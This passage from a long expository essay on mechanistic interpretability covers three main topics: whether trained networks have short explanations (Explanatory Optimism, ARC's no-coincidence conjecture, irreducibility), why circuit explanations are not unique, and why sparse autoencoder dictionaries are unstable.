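The rules work well in the range the network was trained on. At a distance of 3 they predict a negative pull, as if the sun pushed the planet away. The explanation predicts this mistake too, because it correctly describes what the network does. It is short and easy to follow, and one can check it by changing the activations. The network is no longer opaque in any important way, but neither the network nor the person who explained it has learned the law of gravitation. The slope changes at 1.25 and 1.5 because of how training went, not because anything happens at those distances in the solar system.

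Such an explanation is still useful, because a physicist can learn from it not to trust the network beyond a distance of 2. The physicist can also look for a single formula to replace the three lines, as Lemos and colleagues did for their pairwise network, but then has to test the formula on planets rather than on the network. If the explanation had a million rules instead of three, it would be as unreadable as Søgaard's million nested if-then rules, and much of the opacity would remain.

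In biology, there may be no single law to find. Posner and colleagues describe networks trained on the activity of genes in single cells. The circuits researchers found in them reflect which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. These networks also predict the effect of disturbing a gene no better than simpler methods. Biologists would mostly learn about correlations in their data from an accurate explanation of such a network.

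A rule with a narrow range can still be a real discovery. Posner and colleagues treat laws as mechanisms that happen to apply very widely, and on this view a mechanism that operates in only one type of cell is just as real. To test whether a rule describes such a mechanism, biologists have to change something in the cell and see whether the rule still holds.

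## Must there be an explanation for what a network has learned?

Three rules were enough to describe the gravity network in the last example, but another network might predict just as well yet have no description much shorter than its weights. Researchers who look for a shorter description usually assume that one exists.

### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption explicitly and call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to an intelligent system's behaviour, provided the system's knowledge falls within a certain "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of it, where "most" might mean a large share of the variance. To reach this understanding, people may use notes, computers, good teaching and as much time as they need.

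The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. A concept is alien only if no effort, translation or teaching could make it understandable to people. Grandmasters learned unfamiliar patterns from AlphaZero, so those patterns were evidently not alien. When teaching fails, it is harder to tell whether a concept is alien or only unfamiliar, because the lessons may have been poor.

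Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true, and they invite others to prove or refute it. They also leave the complexity classes undefined, so a defender could answer any counterexample by assigning it to a higher class. They take the principle seriously because mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without at least the weak form. That is a good reason to investigate the principle, but it is not evidence that the principle is true.

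They compare the principle to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and suggest that minds above some threshold may be able to understand one another in a similar way. But as Creel pointed out, a person can simulate a network by hand without understanding it. The comparison therefore supports only the claim about simulation, and the claim about understanding would need a separate argument.

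### From generalisation to structure

Ayonrinde and Jaburi do argue for the weaker claim that a network which generalises has learned some structure. They reason that data share the regularities of the world they come from, and that a network can do well on unseen data only to the extent that it has learned these regularities. They define structure as compressibility, so a process has structure if its description takes fewer bits than the observations it produces.

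*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that supports the first step. No single learning method can generalise on completely arbitrary data, so wherever deep learning works, the data must have had some structure that suits it, though the network's version of this structure need not be short.

Learning theory has a standard result about short descriptions. Suppose someone fixes a code for writing down prediction rules before looking at any data, and training then produces a rule that takes K bits in this code. The m training examples are independent draws from the same source as later examples. With probability at least 1 − d, the rule's error rate on new examples exceeds its error rate on the training examples by at most

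√((K·ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2m)

For a rule of 10,000 bits, a million examples and d = 0.01, this is √((6,931 + 4.6)/2,000,000), or about 0.06. If the rule is wrong on 2% of the training examples, we can be 99% confident that it is wrong on at most about 8% of new ones.

The proof works by counting rules. For a single rule chosen in advance, the chance that its error rate in a random sample is more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2mε²). With K bits, one can write down at most 2^K rules, so the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most 2^K·e^(−2mε²). Setting this bound equal to d and solving for ε gives the formula.

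The result shows that a short description implies generalisation, but an optimist needs generalisation to imply a short description. The adding network shows the difference. Its roughly 227,000 numbers take about 7.3 million bits to write down at 32 bits each, and it trained on about 3,800 pairs. The formula then gives an upper limit of 26 on the error rate, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Yet the network got nearly all the unseen pairs right.

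This network also has a much shorter description. A code designed for sums of waves could pick out five frequencies from 56 in 30 bits, and the formula would then give about 0.06. But one has to choose the code before seeing the data, and nobody had a reason to choose this one until Nanda and colleagues analyzed the network. They found the short description by examining the weights and could not have inferred it from the network's success.

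A network can also generalise well when part of what it has learned has no short description. A language model that has learned the world's capitals can answer questions about them in wordings it has never seen. But no rule leads from France to Paris and from Mongolia to Ulaanbaatar, so a complete account of the model has to include the list of countries and their capitals. Success on unseen data is therefore good evidence that a network has learned some structure, but it doesn't reliably indicate how long a description of what the network has learned must be.

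Even a short description may be unintelligible. The largest network in *AlgZoo*, the collection of test cases mentioned earlier, has 1,408 adjustable numbers. At 32 bits each, they take up about as much space as a thousand words of text. If such a network had trained on a million examples, the formula would limit the gap to about 0.12. So we could be fairly sure that it generalises even if we had no idea how it works.

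### Outrageous coincidences

Mathematicians are confident that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π in the long run, although nobody has proved it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers traces this confidence to the principle that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits were threes, there would have to be a reason, and nobody can see what it might be.

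The reason doesn't have to be a proof. Of the odd primes below 100, 13 leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and 11 leave remainder 1. In a certain sense this imbalance persists among larger primes. Mathematicians understand informally why it persists, but they can prove that it does only by assuming strong versions of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture.

A trained network is surprising in a similar way, because it makes far fewer errors than a network of the same design with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* therefore tries to turn Gowers' idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which turn one string of bits into another of the same length through steps that can each be undone. For example, a step might flip a bit, or flip it only if two other bits are both 1, and repeating either step undoes it.

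The circuits in the conjecture work on strings of 3n bits. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n = 10, about a million inputs (2^20) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 of them to do so. The chance that none do is roughly e^(−1,024), which has more than 440 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

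Some circuits have the property anyway. The simplest flips every bit, so every input ending in ten zeros gives an output ending in ten ones. Anyone who knows how this circuit works can see why it has the property. According to the conjecture, there is a reason whenever a circuit has the property, and someone could write that reason down in a certificate of reasonable length.

More exactly, there should be a checking program that takes a circuit and a certificate and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Every circuit with the property should have a certificate of polynomial length that makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no certificate should make it accept.

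A certificate of this kind is weaker than a proof, because it makes the property unsurprising without guaranteeing it. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the remaining 2n thoroughly. Then only 2^n different inputs to the scrambled part matter, and each has a 1 in 2^n chance of ending up with n zeros. On average one of them does, and the chance that none does is about 37%. Some of these circuits therefore have the property by luck, and the only reason anyone can give is that the first n bits don't change. The program has to accept this reason, although it is equally true of the other 63%, which lack the property.

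The tolerance for error is essential. The Alignment Research Center notes that if 99% were replaced with 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Roughly, NP = coNP would mean that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

An earlier version of the conjecture, about circuits that always output 1, turned out to be too easy, because the checking program could try a few random inputs. With the new property, a random test would almost never find an exception, because at n = 100 a typical circuit breaks the rule on only one relevant input in 2^100.

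Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the Alignment Research Center suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to prove it, even if it is true. They can't rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. The Center also says that a refutation might make it lose faith that networks are explainable and change its research direction.

For trained networks, the argument needs an extra step. If a million people each toss a coin 20 times, one of them will probably get 20 heads, simply because there are so many attempts. Training similarly selects for low error on the training examples, so that low error may have an uninteresting explanation, such as that the network has stored the answers, as the adding network did at first. But training never selected the adding network for its answers to the 8,900 or so pairs it had not seen. Guessing all of those correctly would be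 an outrageous coincidence, so the no-coincidence principle is most persuasive as an argument about generalisation.

### A version for neural networks

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a version of the conjecture that uses random neural networks instead. In this version, the surprising property is that no input from a chosen set makes all of the network's outputs negative.

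Suppose a network has ten outputs, each negative half the time, and the set contains 10,000 inputs. Each input has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making all ten outputs negative, so we'd expect about ten such inputs. If the inputs behave independently, the chance that there are none is about 1 in 17,500. With more outputs and a correspondingly larger set, the chance quickly becomes negligible.

This calculation fails for many ordinary networks because their outputs on different inputs aren't independent. The common activation function max(z, 0) is never negative, and its average over normally distributed z is about 0.4. Dunbar and Aaronson show that in a random network with this function, different inputs produce increasingly similar outputs as depth grows. If one input fails to make all outputs negative, most others probably fail too, so there is nothing to explain. Subtracting the average from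 the function gives it a mean of zero and makes the outputs nearly independent. More generally, they show that independence requires a non-linear function whose mean is zero. Their proof ignores some small effects, and for most functions it requires layers whose width grows exponentially with the network's depth.

In their view, a proof of the conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, while a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them in AI models. The second inference seems hasty. A refutation would show that some networks have a rare property for no reason anyone can certify, but training doesn't pick networks at random and might hardly ever produce one of these. A proof wouldn't settle the question for trained networks either.

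### Explanations that nobody can read

A certificate could exist and still be useless to a scientist. The Alignment Research Center does not require people to understand its explanations, and the conjecture as stated doesn't require the certificate to describe a circuit's structure in a natural way. The Center's *Competing with sampling* warns that the explanation of a network might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible.

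These explanations are meant for algorithms to use. Suppose a detector raises an alarm only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating how often the alarm sounds just by running the detector would take about 10^18 trials. An algorithm given the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million trials in total, and multiply the results. A person can understand this explanation too, but the Center expects most networks to be far more complicated.

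It proposes a general principle, the matching sampling principle. Every network should have an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the number of weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random trials would in the same time. The algorithm has to derive its estimate from the network's structure. If it tries 100 inputs and the output is 1 each time, it must not conclude that the output is usually 1 unless the explanation provides a reason.

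Even here, some facts have no further explanation. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit whose output depends on only ten of its 100 input bits and happens to be 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation includes which bits matter, but the algorithm has to count the combinations to get the 49%.

The evidence so far comes mostly from untrained networks. In 2025 the Center had a method that matched random trials on networks with random weights, a sketch of a proof, and partial results for two-layer networks in which training sets only the second layer. The principle may well hold for trained networks, but an explanation as long as the weights fails one of the four tests set out earlier, that it be short, and may fail another, that it be intelligible. Engineers could use such an explanation to estimate rare failures, but it would not help a biologist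 understand what a network had learned about proteins.

### Incompressible weights and irreducible computation

The neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued in 2019 that there need not be any compact account of what a trained network has learned. In their view, we understand a network through its objective, architecture and learning rule.

Counting shows that a compact account need not exist. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) descriptions shorter than n − 10 bits. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. If a network's weights were like a typical string, no description of them could be much shorter than the weights themselves.

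Trained weights, however, are not typical strings. The adding network's training examples follow a simple rule, so a few pages of code and the seed for the random numbers can reproduce all 227,000 weights on the same machine. This compresses the weights enormously, but like the zip file, it doesn't help anyone see how the network adds. A large language model's weights can't be compressed even this way, because reproducing them also requires a vast body of training text.

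An explanation also doesn't have to reproduce the weights. Nanda and colleagues' adding networks started from different random numbers and ended with different weights, but they all used rotation, so much of what can't be compressed in the weights may be irrelevant to the method. The count shows that a network's computation isn't guaranteed to have a short account, but not that any particular network lacks one. The list of capitals more clearly lacks a short account, because its arbitrary details are what the network is supposed to learn.

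Stephen Wolfram, a computer scientist, made a different objection in 2024. He argued that training assembles pieces of irreducible computation, meaning computation whose result nobody can obtain much faster than by carrying it out. His best-known example is older and very simple. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1. In the next row, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. Starting from a single 1, the first rows are

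0001000

0011100

0110010

1101111

The pattern soon looks random, and nobody has found a substantial shortcut for computing the middle cell of the millionth row. Yet one sentence can explain how each row arises. Irreducibility thus prevents us from foreseeing where the steps lead, even though we can describe them. If a network consisted of many such pieces, which training had kept because they happened to work together, we might know every rule and still have no better way to answer why it works than to run it.

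It is difficult to tell whether a computation really is irreducible. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, discuss a formula from population biology, in which each generation's size x determines the next as 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.51, the tenth value is 0.530. Starting from 0.52, it is 0.996. The process is so sensitive to its starting point that it appears to have no shortcut, but it does:

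x_n = sin²(2^n · arcsin √x_0)

This equation lets one calculate the tenth value without the nine before it, although the starting value has to be very precise. Someone who had tried for years to find a shortcut and failed would have been wrong to conclude that there was none. Similarly, a network that nobody has managed to explain may still have an explanation. The adding network looked like a mass of arbitrary numbers before anyone thought of rotations.

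### Explaining the training instead

A network's training may have a compact account even if the trained network does not. Lillicrap and Kording's proposal depends on this, and two papers from 2026 reach very different conclusions about how much such an account could explain.

Stein and Raidl argue that training is a complex system, like an ant colony or the weather. Researchers know the exact rule by which every weight changes, but they can't predict even roughly what will happen, for three reasons. First, small changes in how they choose the starting weights can have large effects. In one study, a network learned from one set of random starting weights but failed to converge from another, drawn from a distribution that differed in a single setting. Second, the weights affect one another, because each training step depends on all the current weights and changes the conditions for the next.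 Third, the result depends on the data in ways that nobody can see. In another study, an imperceptible change to one training image altered the predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

They conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because a network without these properties would no longer learn in the same way. This claim is about how-opacity and doesn't carry over directly to what a network has learned. In the adding networks, for example, the starting weights affected the frequencies but not the method. An account can be stable at a coarser level even when the details are sensitive. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that the way forward may be to find the right degree of coarseness.

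Simon and colleagues are more optimistic. They too attribute the difficulty to complexity, since researchers can directly observe the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule. But they expect a theory of averages and other overall quantities, comparable to the physics of fluids. An engineer can use the speed, density and viscosity of water and the diameter of a pipe to predict whether the flow will be turbulent, without tracking the water's path. Training has some similar regularities. For example, if researchers double both the number of examples per step and the size of each step, and take half as many steps, the weights often follow nearly the same path.

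Both papers cite a 2025 study by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues. Stein and Raidl cite it as evidence that researchers struggle to describe realistic training mathematically. Simon and colleagues, who include Cohen, cite it as a success because it found a simpler equation that closely follows the whole course of training when each step uses all the data. The equation leaves out the rapid back-and-forth movements of the weights but keeps their overall effect, so it is an example of the coarser description that Stein and Raidl recommend. The study doesn't refute their claim that some details are beyond prediction, but it suggests that those details may matter less than they fear.

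A theory of training would still answer a different question from the one a scientist usually asks about a particular network. A doctor who knows the learning rule of an Alzheimer's classifier still doesn't know what the classifier responds to. Similarly, everyone who trained an adding network knew its objective, architecture and learning rule in advance, but did not know from these that it would use rotations. Afterwards, these facts helped explain why the network stopped using memorised answers and why changing the attention layer led to the Pizza method. Simon and colleagues, who compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, accept that a theory at such a low level cannot settle questions of meaning by itself.

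But such a theory could supply the premise that optimists lack. Many researchers believe that training favours simple functions among those that fit the data. If that is true, a network that generalises would tend to have a short description. Simon and colleagues list this as an open question, because researchers have made the idea precise only in very specific settings. Researchers also don't know the right way to measure simplicity. It might be by the length of a program, the size of a circuit or the size of the weights, but people can't necessarily describe a network briefly just because its weights are small.

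### Does an explanation exist before anyone gives it?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe trained networks as containing implicit explanations that researchers can extract. Boge rejects this view. For him, a model is a tool that a conscious agent uses to learn about something, and he is highly sceptical that current networks are such agents. He concludes that a network contains no model of its data unless scientists construct one. He accepts that scientists can associate units in an image network with edges or colours, but he thinks this only suggests models for them to build.

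A comparison with tree rings helps to separate whether a dependence exists from whether it explains anything to anyone. Rings were wider in good years long before anyone used them to study past climates. The tree had no model of the climate, and the rings explained nothing to anyone, but there was already a fact about how they depended on the weather, and a climate scientist who took wide rings as a sign of bad years would have been wrong about it.

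The same is true of the staircase network, whose response to an intervention does not depend on whether anyone has thought of counting switches. Boge's own notion of a functional concept proxy relies on such causal facts. His objection therefore applies to the claim that networks contain explanations, but not to the claim that they contain something an explanation can describe correctly.

He is right about the wording, since people choose an explanation's variables and terms and how those terms translate to the network's units. But they don't choose what the network outputs after an intervention.

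## If an explanation exists, is it the only one, and can it be found?

Because people choose the variables of an explanation, two researchers might explain the same network in different terms, and both explanations might pass every test. This happened with the staircase network, where the count-and-mark account and "at least one minus both" are each correct under their own map. The accounts don't conflict, because "at least one" is the count minus the mark for "both", so anyone who has the values for one account can work out the values for the other. It would be more serious if contradictory explanations could also pass, or if researchers had no practical way to find a good one.

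### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictory explanations in networks small enough to check almost every possibility. Their first network had two hidden layers of three units each and learned the same task as the staircase network. They searched in two ways for explanations built from logic gates such as AND and OR.

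In one search, the team started from parts of the network. They deleted units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still did the task perfectly by themselves. They then listed every way of assigning logic gates to each circuit's units that fitted the activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. In the other search, the team started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network where its variables might be. They tried only two algorithms and tested each placement by swapping activations between runs. They found 159 placements with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

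Larger networks had more explanations. With two units per hidden layer, the median network had 38 gate assignments and 8 placements. With five units, it had about 910,000 gate assignments and 3,700 placements. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one gate assignment. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

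A network can have more than one gate assignment because the line between "on" and "off" can often be drawn in more than one place. In the staircase network, h1 can be 0, 1 or 2. It stands for "at least one switch is up" if "on" means 1 or more, and for "both switches are up" if "on" means 2. Only the first reading works in this network, because under the second, no unit distinguishes one raised switch from none. If a third unit also registered "at least one switch is up", both readings of h1 would work.

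A network with redundant parts can contain several circuits that do the same task. Suppose training had produced two copies of h2, each with an outgoing weight of −2, and that users read any output above one half as "lamp on". With both switches up, the output is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, so the lamp is off. Without one of the copies, the output is 2 − 2 = 0, which still means off. Three circuits therefore do the task perfectly, one with the first copy, one with the second and one with both. But they aren't equally good accounts of how the network works. Deleting either copy never changes the answer, while deleting both turns the lamp on when both switches are up. Together, these results show that the network has two interchangeable parts.

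Some of the 85 circuits may be of this kind. To count as perfect, a circuit only had to do the task in isolation, which shows that it is sufficient but not that the full network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are weaker than full causal abstraction, which requires an account of all the network's states and a causal reason for leaving any part out. They don't think preferring the smallest circuit would solve the problem, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for having one more unit.

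### Standards borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have long had to deal with redundant parts of the brain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons in both halves of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. Either side could evidently keep the plan and restore it in the other, much as either copy of h2 can keep the lamp off.

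Hu and colleagues propose principles for inferring mechanisms. Researchers should ask how much a result depends on how it was measured, and treat their choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis. They should then find out whether the network uses the information they have found, what operation each part performs, and how the parts depend on one another. Finally, they should check which findings stay the same across conditions and networks, and revise their choice of parts if necessary.

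Researchers most easily skip the step from showing that a part matters to showing what it does. If they suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once, but if they damage the region permanently, the song recovers after a while. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that receive signals from this one, so it was a poor guide to what the region itself does. Deleting part of a language model can mislead researchers in the opposite way, because later parts sometimes compensate and make the deleted part look less important than it was.

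These principles would eliminate many bad explanations, but they don't guarantee that only one will be left. Hu and colleagues accept that several levels of description may each capture a different part of the mechanism.

### Maps that do the network's work

If researchers may choose any map they like between an explanation's variables and the network's activations, even a refuted explanation can pass an intervention test. An earlier section rejected the account on which the staircase network derives the mark for "both" from the count, because raising h1 to 2 did not switch on h2. Now translate the hidden layer into two new numbers:

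count = h1

remainder = h2 − max(h1 − 1, 0)

| Raised switches | h1 | h2 | Count | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The translation loses no information, since h2 equals the remainder plus max(count − 1, 0). Suppose we run the network on (1, 0), then set the count to 2 and leave the remainder at 0. Translating back gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so the output is 0, as the rejected account predicts. Every other swap of counts also gives the predicted output. But it was the formula for translating back, not the network, that switched on h2 when the count reached two. And because the remainder is always 0, swapping the count just copies the whole hidden layer from another run.

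*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that something similar is possible for almost any network and any algorithm that do the same task. The proof allows any reversible map within each layer. It assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that suitable activations in each layer can produce any output, and that the network has enough units, with at least one to spare in every layer. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be numbered, as texts can.

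If every input produces distinct activations, a map can identify the input from them and compute the algorithm's intermediate values itself. After a swap, the map can translate back to whatever activations produce the output the algorithm predicts. The network then contributes little more than a record of the input and a way to produce each answer.

The team also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names. When the map was a neural network with up to eight layers, it reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% even on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The problem is therefore wider than the theorem suggests, because the theorem covers only networks that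 give the right answers.

Claims about where a network stores a variable also depend on the map. In another experiment, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to distinguish cases where both pairs matched or neither did from cases where only one did. With linear maps, the intermediate results were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

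The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate activations but cannot carry out a step such as "switch on the mark when the count reaches two". In the staircase example, no linear map produces a single number that distinguishes the counts 0, 1 and 2 and gives the correct result for every swap. In the experiment with names, linear maps' scores roughly followed the language model's progress during training, whereas the most complex maps scored almost perfectly from the start.

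Restricting the map in this way assumes that the network stores information in directions or flat subspaces. The circles in the adding networks satisfy this assumption, because a circle lies in a plane and a linear map can pick out the plane. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store information in other ways. Their dilemma is that linear maps can miss this information, while unrestricted maps can find structure that isn't there. They know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Researchers never settled the same argument about probes, where a powerful probe can compute a quantity instead of reading it from the network.

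Two of the four tests set out earlier reduce the problem. One requires an explanation to be short. Its length should include the map that connects it to the model, so an explanation that needs an eight-layer network as its map is not short. The other test requires an explanation to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, it scored low. However, maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so researchers have to choose test inputs that differ from the training inputs in ways that matter.

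### When are two explanations the same?

Some of the apparent variety may come from counting the same explanation more than once. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the two accounts of the staircase network are equivalent, provided that the map may combine units linearly. Placements of the same algorithm in different units also count as one interpretation, so many of the 159 placements would reduce to a few interpretations. Different algorithms would still count as separate interpretations unless they always occur together.

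Sun and Toneva's test compares two networks without needing an explanation of what either does. It first makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how the network does the task. It then checks whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variants or to those of the other network. If the two networks work in the same way, a network's own variants should be closer about half the time, and the score is near 1. If they work differently, its own variants should be closer nearly every time, and the score is near 0.

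They tried this on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. With 100 variants of each, pairs of networks that shared an algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On the task with two names, pairs of language models from the same family averaged 0.73 or 0.92, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. Other researchers had already found that the two families use different circuits for this task.

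If the test is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one that works in the same way. But to make variants of a real model, they first have to know which parts don't matter. For that they need a circuit, and Méloux and colleagues showed that there may be many. The test also measures similarity by how well a linear formula can turn one network's activations into the other's, so it relies on an assumption much like the one Sutter and colleagues question.

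### Is there one true explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each successful network has a unique ur-explanation, their term for the ideal account of its behaviour. They adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They first argue that a network's success on new data would be a miracle if its internal structure corresponded to nothing in the world. They then argue that the researchers' explanation could hardly predict the activations in every layer and stay accurate under interventions unless it roughly matched the ur-explanation.

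Even if both steps are right, uniqueness doesn't follow. The argument gives us a reason to believe that a successful explanation is roughly true, but if several succeed, we have the same reason to believe each of them. For the tiny network, it would support 159 placements at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that success on such a small network is not very impressive. Apart from some added noise, the network has only four inputs, so there are just 16 ordered pairs to swap between, and an explanation could easily pass by accident, whereas a large language model allows millions of different tests. But a larger network also has more places where an explanation might fit, and the numbers in Méloux and colleagues' study rose steeply with network size.

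The full list of a network's responses to every possible intervention is unique, but it would be far longer than the weights. Shortening it means choosing what to group together and what to leave out, and more than one choice may be reasonable. These choices are what make an explanation non-trivial, so we shouldn't expect that part of it to be unique.

Many philosophers of science accept that the same thing can have more than one explanation. Pluralists hold that several explanations can be right because they answer different questions. The two methods of modular addition and the abstract algorithm that covers both are an example. Méloux and colleagues reply that pluralism doesn't explain their results, because they kept the question and the standard the same. They add that physics has similar cases. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe motion with different basic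 quantities but make identical predictions.

On a more pragmatic view, an explanation only has to let people predict and control the network. Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention can have the expected effect by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, so an explanation based on that intervention misdescribes how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanation still lets people predict and change what the network does. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to correct a fault, but it isn't enough for a biologist who wants to know which regularity the network found in the data, because the unused pathway may have nothing to do with that regularity.

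### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Sparse autoencoders raise the same doubts on a larger scale. If an autoencoder's dictionary lists the features a network really uses, training the autoencoder again should produce roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders on one layer of a small language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. Each dictionary had 32,768 entries.

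The team paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. An entry counted as shared if the direction that detects its feature and the direction that the autoencoder writes back each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. By this measure, 42% of the entries were shared. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a dictionary of about 131,000 entries, the figure was 30%. When the team compared nine autoencoders trained on the small model, about 35% of the entries in each had no match in any of the others. Many of these unmatched entries had clear meanings, so a single run evidently misses features that someone would have found interesting.

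The overlap was higher with smaller dictionaries and longer training. It was also higher for the type of autoencoder described earlier, which uses a sparsity penalty, than for newer designs that fix the number of active entries. Longer training may not fully solve the problem, however, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

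The size of the dictionary also affects what it contains. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, the small dictionary represents a blue square with two entries at strength 1, a total of 2. The larger one uses a single entry at strength 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

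Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, an older language model. They trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of a dictionary to see whether each entry was a sum of simpler directions. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, German, and space and astronomy, but also electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Each entry used four simpler directions on average, and these accounted for 55% of the variance, leaving much of it unexplained.

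Small dictionaries, by contrast, leave features out. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, and adding such entries to the smaller dictionary generally made it more accurate. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of basic features. They advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits their task.

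Another check is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that automatic scoring rated the features of random transformers about as interpretable as those of trained ones. A random transformer still gives each word its own vector, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday" that reflects regularity in the text rather than anything the model has learned. Interpretable features are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything, unless a random network does worse on the same measure. The protein features in *InterPLM* passed a check of this kind.

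Researchers have since made dictionaries more stable. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel, Lubana and colleagues require each direction in an image model's dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations, which leaves less room for arbitrary choices. Hu and colleagues (2026) report that separately trained autoencoders can disagree about individual features but agree about the subspaces those features occupy. If this holds generally, researchers should make claims about the subspace and treat a single feature as one convenient way of describing it.

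The instability casts more doubt on the idea of a complete inventory than on particular findings. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California, for example, their result didn't depend on whether another autoencoder would have divided the same activations the same way. Similarly, researchers used a dictionary to arrive at the proposed link between DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease, but whether the link holds depends on measurements of blood samples.

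### The cost of searching

A network with 300 hidden units has 2^300, or about 10^90, possible subsets of units, so nobody can test them all. Even in networks with at most five units per hidden layer, Méloux and colleagues had to skip circuits that kept 70% or more of the network's components, because there were too many. Researchers who work on large models therefore use shortcuts, and they usually can't tell whether these have missed a better circuit.

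Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham examined whether a clever algorithm could avoid this in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). They defined a range of search problems for ordinary layered networks without attention, such as finding the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network, and proved that many of these problems are NP-hard. No algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Many of the problems remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough, or if certain features of the network or circuit are small.

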